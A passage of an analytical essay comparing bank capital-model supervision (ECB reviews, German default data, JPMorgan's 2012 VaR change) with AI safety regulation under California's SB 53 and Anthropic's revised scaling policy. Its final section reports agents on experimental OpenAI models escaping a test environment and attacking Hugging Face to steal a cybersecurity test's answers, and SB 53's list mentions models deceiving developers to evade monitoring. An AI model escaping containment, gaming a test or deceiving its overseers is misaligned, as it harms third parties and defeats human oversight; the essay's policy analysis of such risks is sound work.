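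The ECB also reviewed how 55 banks governed their models, mainly through documents, questionnaires and short visits. It identified 639 departures from its guide but only 45 breaches of the rules. The most common breaches concerned validation, the check that should have caught errors like these before a supervisor did. Two-thirds of the banks left their estimates out of some internal processes where the ECB encouraged their use, such as debt collection and early warnings of trouble. This suggests that the use test had been applied loosely.

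### Low-default portfolios

The most serious problems were in models for loans to large companies, other banks and specialised projects, where defaults are rare. The 76 investigations of these models produced an average of 22 findings each, and 38% of the findings were severe. Of the investigations that covered loss given default (LGD), 96% led to at least one severe finding on probability of default (PD) or LGD.

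Scarce data was a major cause, and it affects LGD even more than PD. A bank learns about PD from every borrower, including those that stay solvent, but it learns about LGD only from those that default. A bank that lends to 1,000 large companies with a true PD of 0.2% should expect two defaults a year, or 14 over the seven years of data that Basel II requires for corporate LGD. From those 14 cases it must estimate how losses vary with collateral, industry and the state of the economy. Some of the recoveries will also be unfinished, since banks that set a time limit for them most often chose between four and ten years.

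Banks used substitutes for the missing defaults. Only 27% of the PD models ranked borrowers by characteristics that had predicted actual defaults. Another 26% tried to reproduce the ratings of outside agencies, and 16% relied entirely on expert judgement. These substitutes may be better than a handful of the bank's own defaults, but the bank has to show that they suit its borrowers. Where banks set their PDs with outside or pooled data, 57% had not properly checked whether the data were representative. For LGD, 54% of the investigations found that the bank did not base its estimates on its recorded losses at all.

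Other defects had little to do with scarce data. More than half of the banks had set no limit on how often staff could override the model, and about a third did not compare its performance before and after overrides. A fifth of the PD models had no margin of conservatism. Several banks had not recalibrated their models since the financial crisis.

The ECB often had no reliable way to calculate the right figure. When it doubted a bank's estimates of loss given default in general, it set a floor at the standard value. In a few cases it also distrusted the estimates of probability of default, and set the floor at the full standardised requirement. A supervisor can set these floors without knowing the true risk, but doing so gives up some of the precision that was the reason for allowing internal models. Calculating the right figure would be even harder for catastrophic AI risks.

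The ECB simulated the effect of its limitations and found that average LGD estimates would vary considerably less between banks. Most of this reduction follows from the method, since banks subject to the same floor will end up with similar figures, which are easier to compare but not necessarily more accurate. The Basel Committee had reached a related conclusion in its final Basel III standards, which no longer allow banks to estimate LGD for some of these portfolios.

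### Reported and actual defaults in Germany

The ECB's review mainly tested whether models complied with the rules, but a compliant model can still predict badly. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared banks' estimates with what happened to their borrowers, using 2008 to 2012 data from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

In Germany, 45 banks adopted the IRB approach after Basel II took effect in 2007. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for each. For several years, each bank had some loans under approved models and others awaiting approval. It estimated PDs for both groups, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its capital requirement. If the recession had only surprised banks, their estimates should have been too low in both groups.

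| Year | Approved portfolios: reported PD | Approved portfolios: actual default rate | Portfolios awaiting approval: reported PD | Portfolios awaiting approval: actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

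Defaults under approved models exceeded the estimates in every year. In the portfolios awaiting approval, the estimates were slightly too high in every year.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower. To rule this out, Behn and his co-authors looked at firms that had borrowed from more than one of these banks, with one loan under an approved model and another under a model awaiting approval. PD describes the borrower, not the loan, so the banks should have produced similar figures for the same firm in the same year. But the estimates under approved models were 22% to 29% lower.

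Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under approved models, which Behn and colleagues take as a sign that the banks knew these loans were riskier than reported. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults because the register does not record interest rates. The researchers could infer them only for a small part of the sample, using repayments and company accounts.

The gap was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported PDs, the average was 0.06%, but 0.53% of borrowers defaulted. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower PDs for the same firm. Behn and his co-authors calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the approved portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

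That total is only a rough estimate. A PD should reflect a long-run average, and the five years studied include a deep recession. About €24 billion of the total also comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs. Sorting loans by reported PD may exaggerate the gap there, because it groups together borrowers whose risk banks had underestimated by chance. Neither problem explains why the same banks did not underestimate defaults in the portfolios awaiting approval.

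The study also suggests why supervisors missed the problem. A supervisor might have noticed if banks had lowered their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the IRB approach, but banks did not do so significantly. The underestimation was greater for new loans. Compared with loans made in the year before the reform, estimates for loans made in the year after it fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 and about one point more in 2010. Approved models were also slightly better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, so a supervisor who tested only how well the models ranked borrowers would have been reassured.

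A bank could have caused this without changing the model, by leaving out unfavourable information that depends on judgement, such as doubts about a firm's managers. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and they consider a more innocent explanation. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan. Its new loans will then include many borrowers whose risk it has unintentionally underestimated. In both cases the bank holds too little capital.

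### Missed at approval, corrected later

One reading of this evidence is that approval failed. Inspectors found basic mistakes in how banks averaged default rates, which an examiner could have caught by repeating the calculation. The German data show large underestimates as early as 2008, but the ECB's inspections did not begin until 2017. For much of that time, including the financial crisis, banks could use defective models to hold less capital than regulators had intended.

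Unclear rules account for some of the findings. A few countries had told banks which years to include in their long-run default rates, but most had given no explicit guidance, and banks there generally used whatever data they had. The ECB acknowledges that it therefore issued some findings against methods that national supervisors had accepted, but it does not say how many. For low-default portfolios, about 2.4% of the findings in its decisions had no basis in binding rules. The rest concerned legal requirements, some of which were vague enough to support more than one interpretation. In those cases the rules were more at fault than the examiners, but the bank's capital could still be too low.

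A more favourable reading is that supervision worked because it continued after approval. The ECB could enter the banks, demand their data, order them to correct their models and raise capital requirements immediately. If approval had been permanent, the ECB would have had to leave the defects in place or wait for new legislation. The German results strengthen this argument, because even a careful examiner cannot find a problem at approval if it arises in loans made later.

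The second reading explains more convincingly how the defects were corrected, but it doesn't excuse the delay. National supervisors already had continuing powers over these models, and banks already had to validate them every year. The ECB added common tests and comparisons between banks, in what was then its supervisors' largest project. Supervisors can make little use of their power to reopen approvals if they seldom have the staff or comparative data to do so.

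Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors would be enough. Once an estimate determines a bank's capital, the bank has a reason to change its behaviour in ways that make the estimate less accurate, even if the supervisor built the model. They suggest that simpler rules, which leave banks less discretion, could work better. The ECB still relied on detailed inspection, but its floors also limited how much a bank could gain from its own estimates.

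The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their internal models to calculate capital requirements, subject to the limitations and repairs it had ordered. It had not yet tested whether the repaired models predicted defaults any better. For the weakest models, a floor at the standard value removed the capital saving from the bank's own estimates, so the ECB could let a bank keep its model without trusting the results.

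## The United States: a failed model change at JPMorgan and the retreat from approved models

American regulators allowed only the advanced version of the IRB approach and required the largest banks to use it. The final rule also kept the draft's requirement that banks complete a satisfactory parallel run of at least four quarters.

The US rule took effect in April 2008, and the first banks left the parallel run in 2014, after nearly six years in a stage that could have lasted one. During the financial crisis, no American bank could use an approved credit model to hold less capital, while German banks were already reporting default probabilities well below actual default rates.

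When approval came, it brought large banks little benefit, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had barred them from using their models to go below the capital requirement that applied to other banks. The bank in the earlier example has 10 billion of loans to unrated companies. Its standardised requirement is 800 million, and its own estimates produce a requirement of 557 million. If these loans were its only assets, it could hold 580 million under Basel III's output floor. In the United States it would need the full 800 million, even after paying for the model.

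Separate, older rules covered trading, and banks had used their own models to calculate capital for market risk since the late 1990s. JPMorgan, the largest American bank, replaced one of its trading models in January 2012. The new model understated the bank's risk, and nobody outside the bank stopped JPMorgan from using it.

### A portfolio over its limit

The model measured value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, it should lose more than that on about five trading days in every hundred. VaR does not measure how large those losses would be. JPMorgan set VaR limits for its divisions, so a division whose measured VaR fell could take more risk without asking for a higher limit.

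The Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its London branch ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the creditworthiness of companies. A US Senate subcommittee investigated the portfolio's losses and published a report in March 2013. The subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, summarised the evidence in a letter to bank regulators that May, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

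In late 2011, JPMorgan's senior managers told the CIO to reduce its RWA. Traders estimated that doing this by selling positions would cost between $400 million and $516 million. Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the CIO's credit and equity trading, proposed changing three of the models used to calculate RWA. He estimated that this would cut RWA by $7 billion, compared with $2 billion from changing the positions. In January, a trader's presentation put the portfolio's RWA at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard model and $20.9 billion under one that the CIO was developing. At a capital requirement of 8%, the difference is about $1.6 billion of capital. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who had supplied the lower figure, later called it "not realistic" because the bank might not adopt his changes.

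Hagan was already working on VaR. In the early summer of 2011, Martin-Artajo had asked him for new models that would produce lower results. In October, Martin-Artajo asked for a related model, which the bank would use for its daily risk management and its reports to investors. Hagan built it in two months, under pressure to finish quickly.

JPMorgan had a reasonable argument for replacing the old model. Losses should have exceeded its 95% VaR on about five days in a hundred, but Hagan told the subcommittee that they had not done so once in the previous year. If each of 250 trading days had an independent 5% chance of such a loss, a year without one would occur about three times in a million. Trading losses tend to cluster, so the true probability was higher, but the old model had probably been too cautious for the 2011 portfolio. This does not show that it was too cautious for the larger,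 riskier portfolio of 2012, or that Hagan's replacement was accurate.

### The new model and its spreadsheets

In January 2012, the CIO exceeded its own VaR limit and the bank-wide limit on four consecutive days. Rather than reduce the positions, CIO staff pressed for quick approval of Hagan's model, which they expected to lower the portfolio's VaR by 44%. The bank's Model Review Group, which was responsible for validation, approved the model despite unanswered questions about how it worked and how the CIO would run it. The CIO switched models on 30 January (Metrick 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*). VaR immediately fell by half, which ended the breach.

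The new model ran on spreadsheets. Staff made mistakes entering trading data by hand, and repeated corrections to the formulas that combined the spreadsheets introduced more errors. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that one spreadsheet, when measuring changes in rates, divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 90 to 110, the change of 20 is 20% of the average but only 10% of the sum. The error halved the measured volatility, which lowered VaR. According to a case summary by Forensic Legibility, it is disputed whether the error was an accident.

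The CIO had predicted a fall of 44%, so the model seemed to be working as planned when the fall was 50%. If the fall had been a surprise, someone might have checked the formulas. A parallel run would not necessarily have helped, because the people comparing the two models already believed that the old one was wrong.

Suppose the limit was $100 million and the old model put VaR at $105 million. If the new model halved that figure, the traders could almost double their risk before reaching the limit again. In the first three months of 2012, the face value of the contracts in the CIO's portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. The subcommittee compared the two models and found that the old one would have shown further breaches.

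JPMorgan had another warning from its comprehensive risk measure, an estimate of what a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress. The capital rules required the bank to calculate it. The CIO's figure more than quadrupled in under seven weeks, reaching $6.3 billion by the end of February, but a senior CIO risk manager dismissed it as "garbage".

The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion, about three times its revenue over its first five years. Levin treated the near match between this loss and the measure's estimate as evidence that the measure was accurate. One result can't establish that, because the measure was meant to estimate a loss that would occur about one year in a hundred, not the most likely loss. It still gave a correct warning, before the large trades of late March, that the portfolio had become much more dangerous.

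The CIO's head ordered an end to new trades on 23 March, but the existing positions kept losing money. JPMorgan then discovered that the London traders had overvalued their positions, and it added $660 million to its recorded first-quarter losses. In May it withdrew the new VaR model and went back to the old one, which nearly doubled the CIO's VaR.

A correct VaR would have left the portfolio in open breach of a bank-wide limit, and someone would have had to raise the limit or order the traders to cut their positions. Still, the faulty model was not used to choose the trades, and managers who dismissed one warning might have dismissed another.

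### What the regulator knew and what the rules required

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, was JPMorgan's main regulator. The bank had disclosed repeated breaches of the CIO's risk limits in its routine reports, and the Senate report criticised the OCC for failing to investigate them. JPMorgan's published VaR also changed sharply when the bank switched models, and Levin noted that no regulator objected at the time.

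The OCC examined the bank's VaR models closely only after the losses. In November 2012 it called the bank's management of them "an unsafe and unsound banking practice". JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that its own validators had disapproved. For several years it had also used the CIO's VaR model for calculating capital without the internal approval that its procedures required. The model lacked approval because its developers had not supplied the documents that the Model Review Group requested, and the group did not report this to senior management. The OCC concluded that the group lacked the standing to challenge the people whose models it reviewed. The OCC also made the bank recalculate and raise its risk-weighted assets.

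The OCC also found that JPMorgan had never obtained a supervisory approval it needed for the CIO's portfolio. The capital rules required the bank to get permission before using its own VaR model for specific risk, the risk of price movements peculiar to one issuer. The OCC had not noticed earlier that the bank was using the model without permission.

JPMorgan used one VaR model, at the 99% level, to calculate regulatory capital, and another, at the 95% level, for internal risk management and reports to investors. The CIO replaced its 95% model in January, and the change went only to the bank's own Model Review Group for approval. Since January 2013, a bank has needed its regulator's prior written approval for any internal model that it uses to calculate capital for market risk. It must also promptly notify the regulator of any change to such a model that would materially alter its RWA. These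 rules would still not cover a model used only to set trading limits.

Levin asked regulators to reconsider allowing banks to use different VaR models for different audiences. The use test addresses the same problem in lending. If JPMorgan had been required to use the same VaR model for capital and trading limits, a model change that relaxed the limits would also have gone to the regulator.

### Controlling changes as well as first use

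If an examiner had approved JPMorgan's cautious old model in 2011, that approval would have offered no protection against the model's replacement. A bank has the most reason to change its model when the existing one produces an unwelcome result, just as an AI developer might loosen its safety framework just before a new model fails the framework's tests. A supervisor could therefore treat any change proposed while the bank is breaching a risk limit as suspect, and keep the old limit in force until somebody independent has tested the new model.

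The ECB's floor on capital savings from model changes applies a similar idea. An equivalent rule for trading limits would have let JPMorgan start using Hagan's model in January but kept its measured VaR at 98% of the old figure. The CIO would still have been over its limit, so it would have gained almost nothing by rushing the approval. Such a rule might delay a legitimate correction to an overcautious model, but the bank could have traded within its existing limits while it waited.

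Controls on model changes can still miss a bank that keeps the same models but changes which positions it assigns to them. In March 2012, Hagan proposed dividing the CIO's derivatives between two capital models to produce the lowest total requirement. He thought the bank might be leaving $6.3 billion "on the table". He did not regard this as abuse, because he considered the formula arbitrary. Several colleagues told him not to put such proposals in writing. The bank then let the CIO choose the initial split that minimised its RWA and assign new trades in the same way, but did not let it move positions afterwards. A supervisor therefore has to approve the boundary between models as well as the models.

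### The 2026 proposal to stop using credit models

Levin wanted regulators to promote standardised models and limit banks' discretion over their own. In March 2026, the three federal banking agencies went further for credit risk, proposing that the largest banks stop using internal models to calculate capital for it and for operational risk (losses from failures such as fraud, lawsuits and computer breakdowns). RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) summarises the agencies' aims as greater consistency, greater sensitivity to risk and a simpler design.

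The law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) adds that, for operational and market risk, the agencies want to avoid the uncertainty and volatility they associate with the current models. Capital for operational risk would depend on the bank's volume of business, with no adjustment for its own past losses. Large banks would also calculate RWA under one set of rules instead of two, ending nearly two decades of building, examining and running credit models alongside the standardised calculation.

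Banks' own judgements would still affect their capital. A loan to a company would have a risk weight of 65% if the bank's internal rating system classed the borrower as investment grade, and 100% otherwise. The rating system would have to meet set conditions. For a $100 million loan, the basic requirement would be $5.2 million or $8 million. Classing the borrower as investment grade would therefore cut the requirement by $2.8 million, a larger cut than the bank in the earlier example got by halving its PD estimate. The 2023 version of the proposal limited the lower weight to companies with publicly traded shares or debt, and their subsidiaries. The 2026 version drops that condition, so it would rely on banks' ratings of many companies that outsiders know much less about.

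The agencies would keep internal models for market risk, but a bank would need supervisory approval and each trading desk would have to qualify separately. Under the current rules, banks model market risk for the whole enterprise, and a good overall result can hide a poor result at one desk. The new tests would compare the gains and losses calculated by the risk model with those from the desk's own pricing systems. They would also check whether the model's estimates of past extreme losses had been conservative enough. A desk with a seriously deficient model would have to use the standardised approach, which usually requires more capital. For the first three years, however, a desk would not have to switch to that approach for failing the comparison of gains and losses.

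Testing by desk would have made the CIO's portfolio harder to overlook, but it might not have caught everything, because the London traders were overvaluing their positions. A test that relies on a desk's own valuations is weak if the desk has distorted them, so the supervisor also needs independent prices.

Few banks seem to want approval on these terms. *Risk.net* reported in *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction* that only four banks were known to be applying to use internal models for market risk under the new Basel rules. This may be because passing the tests costs more than the models save in capital, so the low number does not show that the models are inaccurate. In the United States, respondents to the 2023 proposal asked the agencies to allow internal models for losses from defaults by issuers of traded bonds and shares. The agencies refused again in 2026, but let banks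 make a single standardised calculation for the whole firm.

Giving up credit models need not mean lower capital requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the agencies projected the proposal would raise the largest banks' required capital by 1.6%, compared with 9% for a wider group of banks under the 2023 version. Combined with three other recent rules and proposals, it would leave the requirement 6% lower overall. As of 14 April 2026, the plan to remove the models was still a proposal.

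### Guidance without enforceable standards

Most of a bank's models never affect its capital requirement. Banks use them to set trading limits, price loans or detect fraud, and no rule requires a supervisor to approve them before use. From 2011, US regulators oversaw these models through guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for independent experts to subject each model to "effective challenge". In 2012, the OCC criticised JPMorgan's Model Review Group for failing to provide this challenge.

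The agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It still describes effective challenge by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to change a model. But it creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC could reach its harshest conclusion about JPMorgan again, but it would have to show that the bank's practices were unsafe or unsound, not just that they departed from the guidance. That may be difficult before a bank has lost money.

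Two of the changes are relevant to what happened at JPMorgan. SR 26-2 lets a bank use a model before validation for reasons such as an urgent business need, and recommends extra attention to the model's weaknesses and controls such as limits on its use. The CIO could have described its breached limit as urgent. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. A VaR model would still qualify because it applies statistical theory, but a bank might wrongly treat a supporting spreadsheet as outside the guidance. At JPMorgan, a single division in such a spreadsheet helped to halve the bank's measured risk.

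SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers simpler AI models. A bank must use its own risk management and governance to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says that regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

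## California's SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law lets California penalise a large AI developer for departing from its own safety framework, but the developer decides what the framework contains. American bank supervisors, by contrast, now have detailed guidance on models but cannot enforce it directly.

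### Duties by size of developer

SB 53 covers a company as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the 10^26-operation threshold. A covered company is a large developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides the main duties as follows.

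| Subject | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
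| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| False or misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk | Also none about compliance with its framework |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row leaves a gap because the penalty section applies only to large developers. A company with revenue of $400 million that hid a critical safety incident would break the law, but the state would have to rely on some other statute to punish it.

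A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. Three concern testing and response: how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Another four are internal governance, the use of outside assessors, incident response, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The last three are how the developer draws on national and international standards, when it will update the framework, and how it manages risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's own oversight.

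The law allows a developer to publish the report on a new model on the day of release and requires no review period beforehand, so customers and outside experts may first see the safety results when the model comes out. The developer must also publish a report for a substantially modified version of an old model, but it defines what counts as substantial in its own framework. In the EU, by contrast, public authorities write the criteria that separate a bank's material model changes from its minor ones.

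Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send the full version to an official, whereas a bank must explain even a vendor's proprietary method to its supervisor.

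### What officials and employees can learn

Large developers send their internal-use summaries only to the state, at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise deals with disasters and security threats. They send them quarterly, or on another reasonable schedule if they notify Cal OES in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. They go further than the published reports because they cover the period before release, when only the developer has the model. But Cal OES receives a summary of whatever assessment the developer chose to make, and has no stated power to demand the test results behind it.

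The duty to report incidents is narrower than its name suggests. A critical safety incident is one of these events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

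If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of even the most capable model's weights would not meet the first of these definitions until somebody was hurt. Bank supervisors usually want to know about a failed control while they can still prevent a loss.

Employees may know about such failures earlier. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that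 it would have taken the same action anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing this group. An engineer on a product team who discovers a dangerous flaw may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a developer with a weak framework can create a danger without violating it.

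### Where the law stops

A large developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. False or misleading statements are exempt if they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and its size depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, though a court might find several violations in one episode.

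SB 53 does not list an inadequate framework among its grounds for enforcement. The statute requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but does not assign any official to review their frameworks. The Attorney General could presumably sue over a framework that left out one of the ten required subjects, but would have a much harder case against one that covered all ten badly.

Basel II defines default for every bank, but SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it defines its own thresholds. Suppose one developer sets its threshold for biological risk at a model that can help a novice produce a known pathogen, and another sets it at a model that can design a new pathogen unaided. Both have described a threshold, but the second developer could release far more dangerous models before its framework required any extra protection.

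The penalty for breaking one's own framework may even discourage developers from writing ambitious ones. A developer can clearly break a promise to withhold a model until two outside laboratories have failed to defeat its filters, but can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". A supervisor can refuse a bank's application for being evasive, whereas under SB 53 an evasive framework lowers the developer's legal risk, and only criticism from readers, customers or employees discourages it.

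An early dispute showed how such a case might arise. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that level but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. The complaint was possible because the published framework gave outsiders a standard to compare with the company's conduct. But the Midas Project could see only what OpenAI had published about its safeguards, and it could not bring the case itself.

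Making the requirements stricter would probably take new legislation. According to the Assembly committee, amendments removed the rule-making power that an earlier version of the bill gave the Attorney General. The final text lets Cal OES make regulations only to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting. The ECB, by comparison, could rewrite its guide to internal models and send inspectors to apply it without a new law.

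### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53. It had already published its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability, regardless of what competitors did.

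A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it currently defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

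In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good. The policy does not promise a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in.

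Anthropic (2026) published its reasons on the same day. The company had found its capability thresholds more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic also thought that governments had moved slowly and that no company could implement the most demanding safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

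The policy also argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". But the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that such commitments from any laboratory were worthless.

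Anthropic also added safeguards. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer can criticise the company in public but cannot stop a release.

SB 53 had little bearing on the change, because the promise to pause was not in the document that the law covers. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and said that the RSP would remain voluntary. The law requires Anthropic to follow the compliance framework, but it applies to the RSP mainly through its ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. Openly withdrawing a promise is not misleading. Any developer can similarly keep commitments that might prove burdensome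 out of the document it can be penalised for breaking.

If the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic would have met SB 53's requirement for changing it. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect. SB 53 sets no test for the justification. When it published the compliance framework, Anthropic had praised the law because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The law does make that difficult, but it allows a developer to abandon a commitment openly.

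The 30 days start when the framework is modified, so the text seems to let a developer loosen its framework, release a model under the looser version the same day, and tell the public weeks later.

A bank that wanted to loosen an approved model could also start using the new version soon after applying. But under the ECB's floor, it would get almost none of the capital saving until investigators had examined the change, and the ECB could still refuse the change or attach a limitation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, and the change then takes full effect at once.

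A bank supervisor would take some of Anthropic's reasons seriously. A threshold that cannot separate dangerous models from safe ones is a measurement problem like the one banks have with low-default portfolios. Banks usually respond by adding a margin of conservatism, and Anthropic says it did much the same by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. The argument about competitors would not help a bank, because its supervisor can inspect rivals that use laxer models and hold them to the same requirements. Anthropic has no such supervisor, and SB 53 holds each competitor only to its own framework.

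The new policy says that the best way to carry out the industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate. One argument could cover a broad category of models, so a developer would not need a new decision for every release.

The comparison is imperfect because JPMorgan replaced its trading model while it was over its risk limit, whereas Anthropic says it restructured its policy before reaching the higher levels of capability. An approval rule would also have required frequent work from a supervisor, since Anthropic issued three more versions of the RSP by 26 May, making four in about three months. Some may have been too minor to need approval, but someone would have had to decide which.

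### The attack on Hugging Face

The first large incident after SB 53 took effect fell outside its reporting rules. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local reported that around 700 agents took part, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, and KQED reported that it did so days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

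At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of Cal OES said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It fell short because nobody was killed or injured, and an attack on one company's servers causes far less than the $1 billion of damage in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The provision on models that deceive their developer is the closest fit, but it also requires materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer can dispute.

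State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom had vetoed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked for changes. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says the company wanted developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. SB 53 already counts risks from developing and internally using a model as catastrophic risks if they are large enough. The greater obstacle to reporting was probably the amount of harm required, and OpenAI's wording would remove that requirement for this type of attack.

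Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. That last allegation resembles a breach of SB 53, but the law penalises a developer for breaking its published framework, not every internal policy. Boone (2026), in *California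 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The older laws offer these remedies, which SB 53's penalty section does not.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. A spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The court has not yet ruled.

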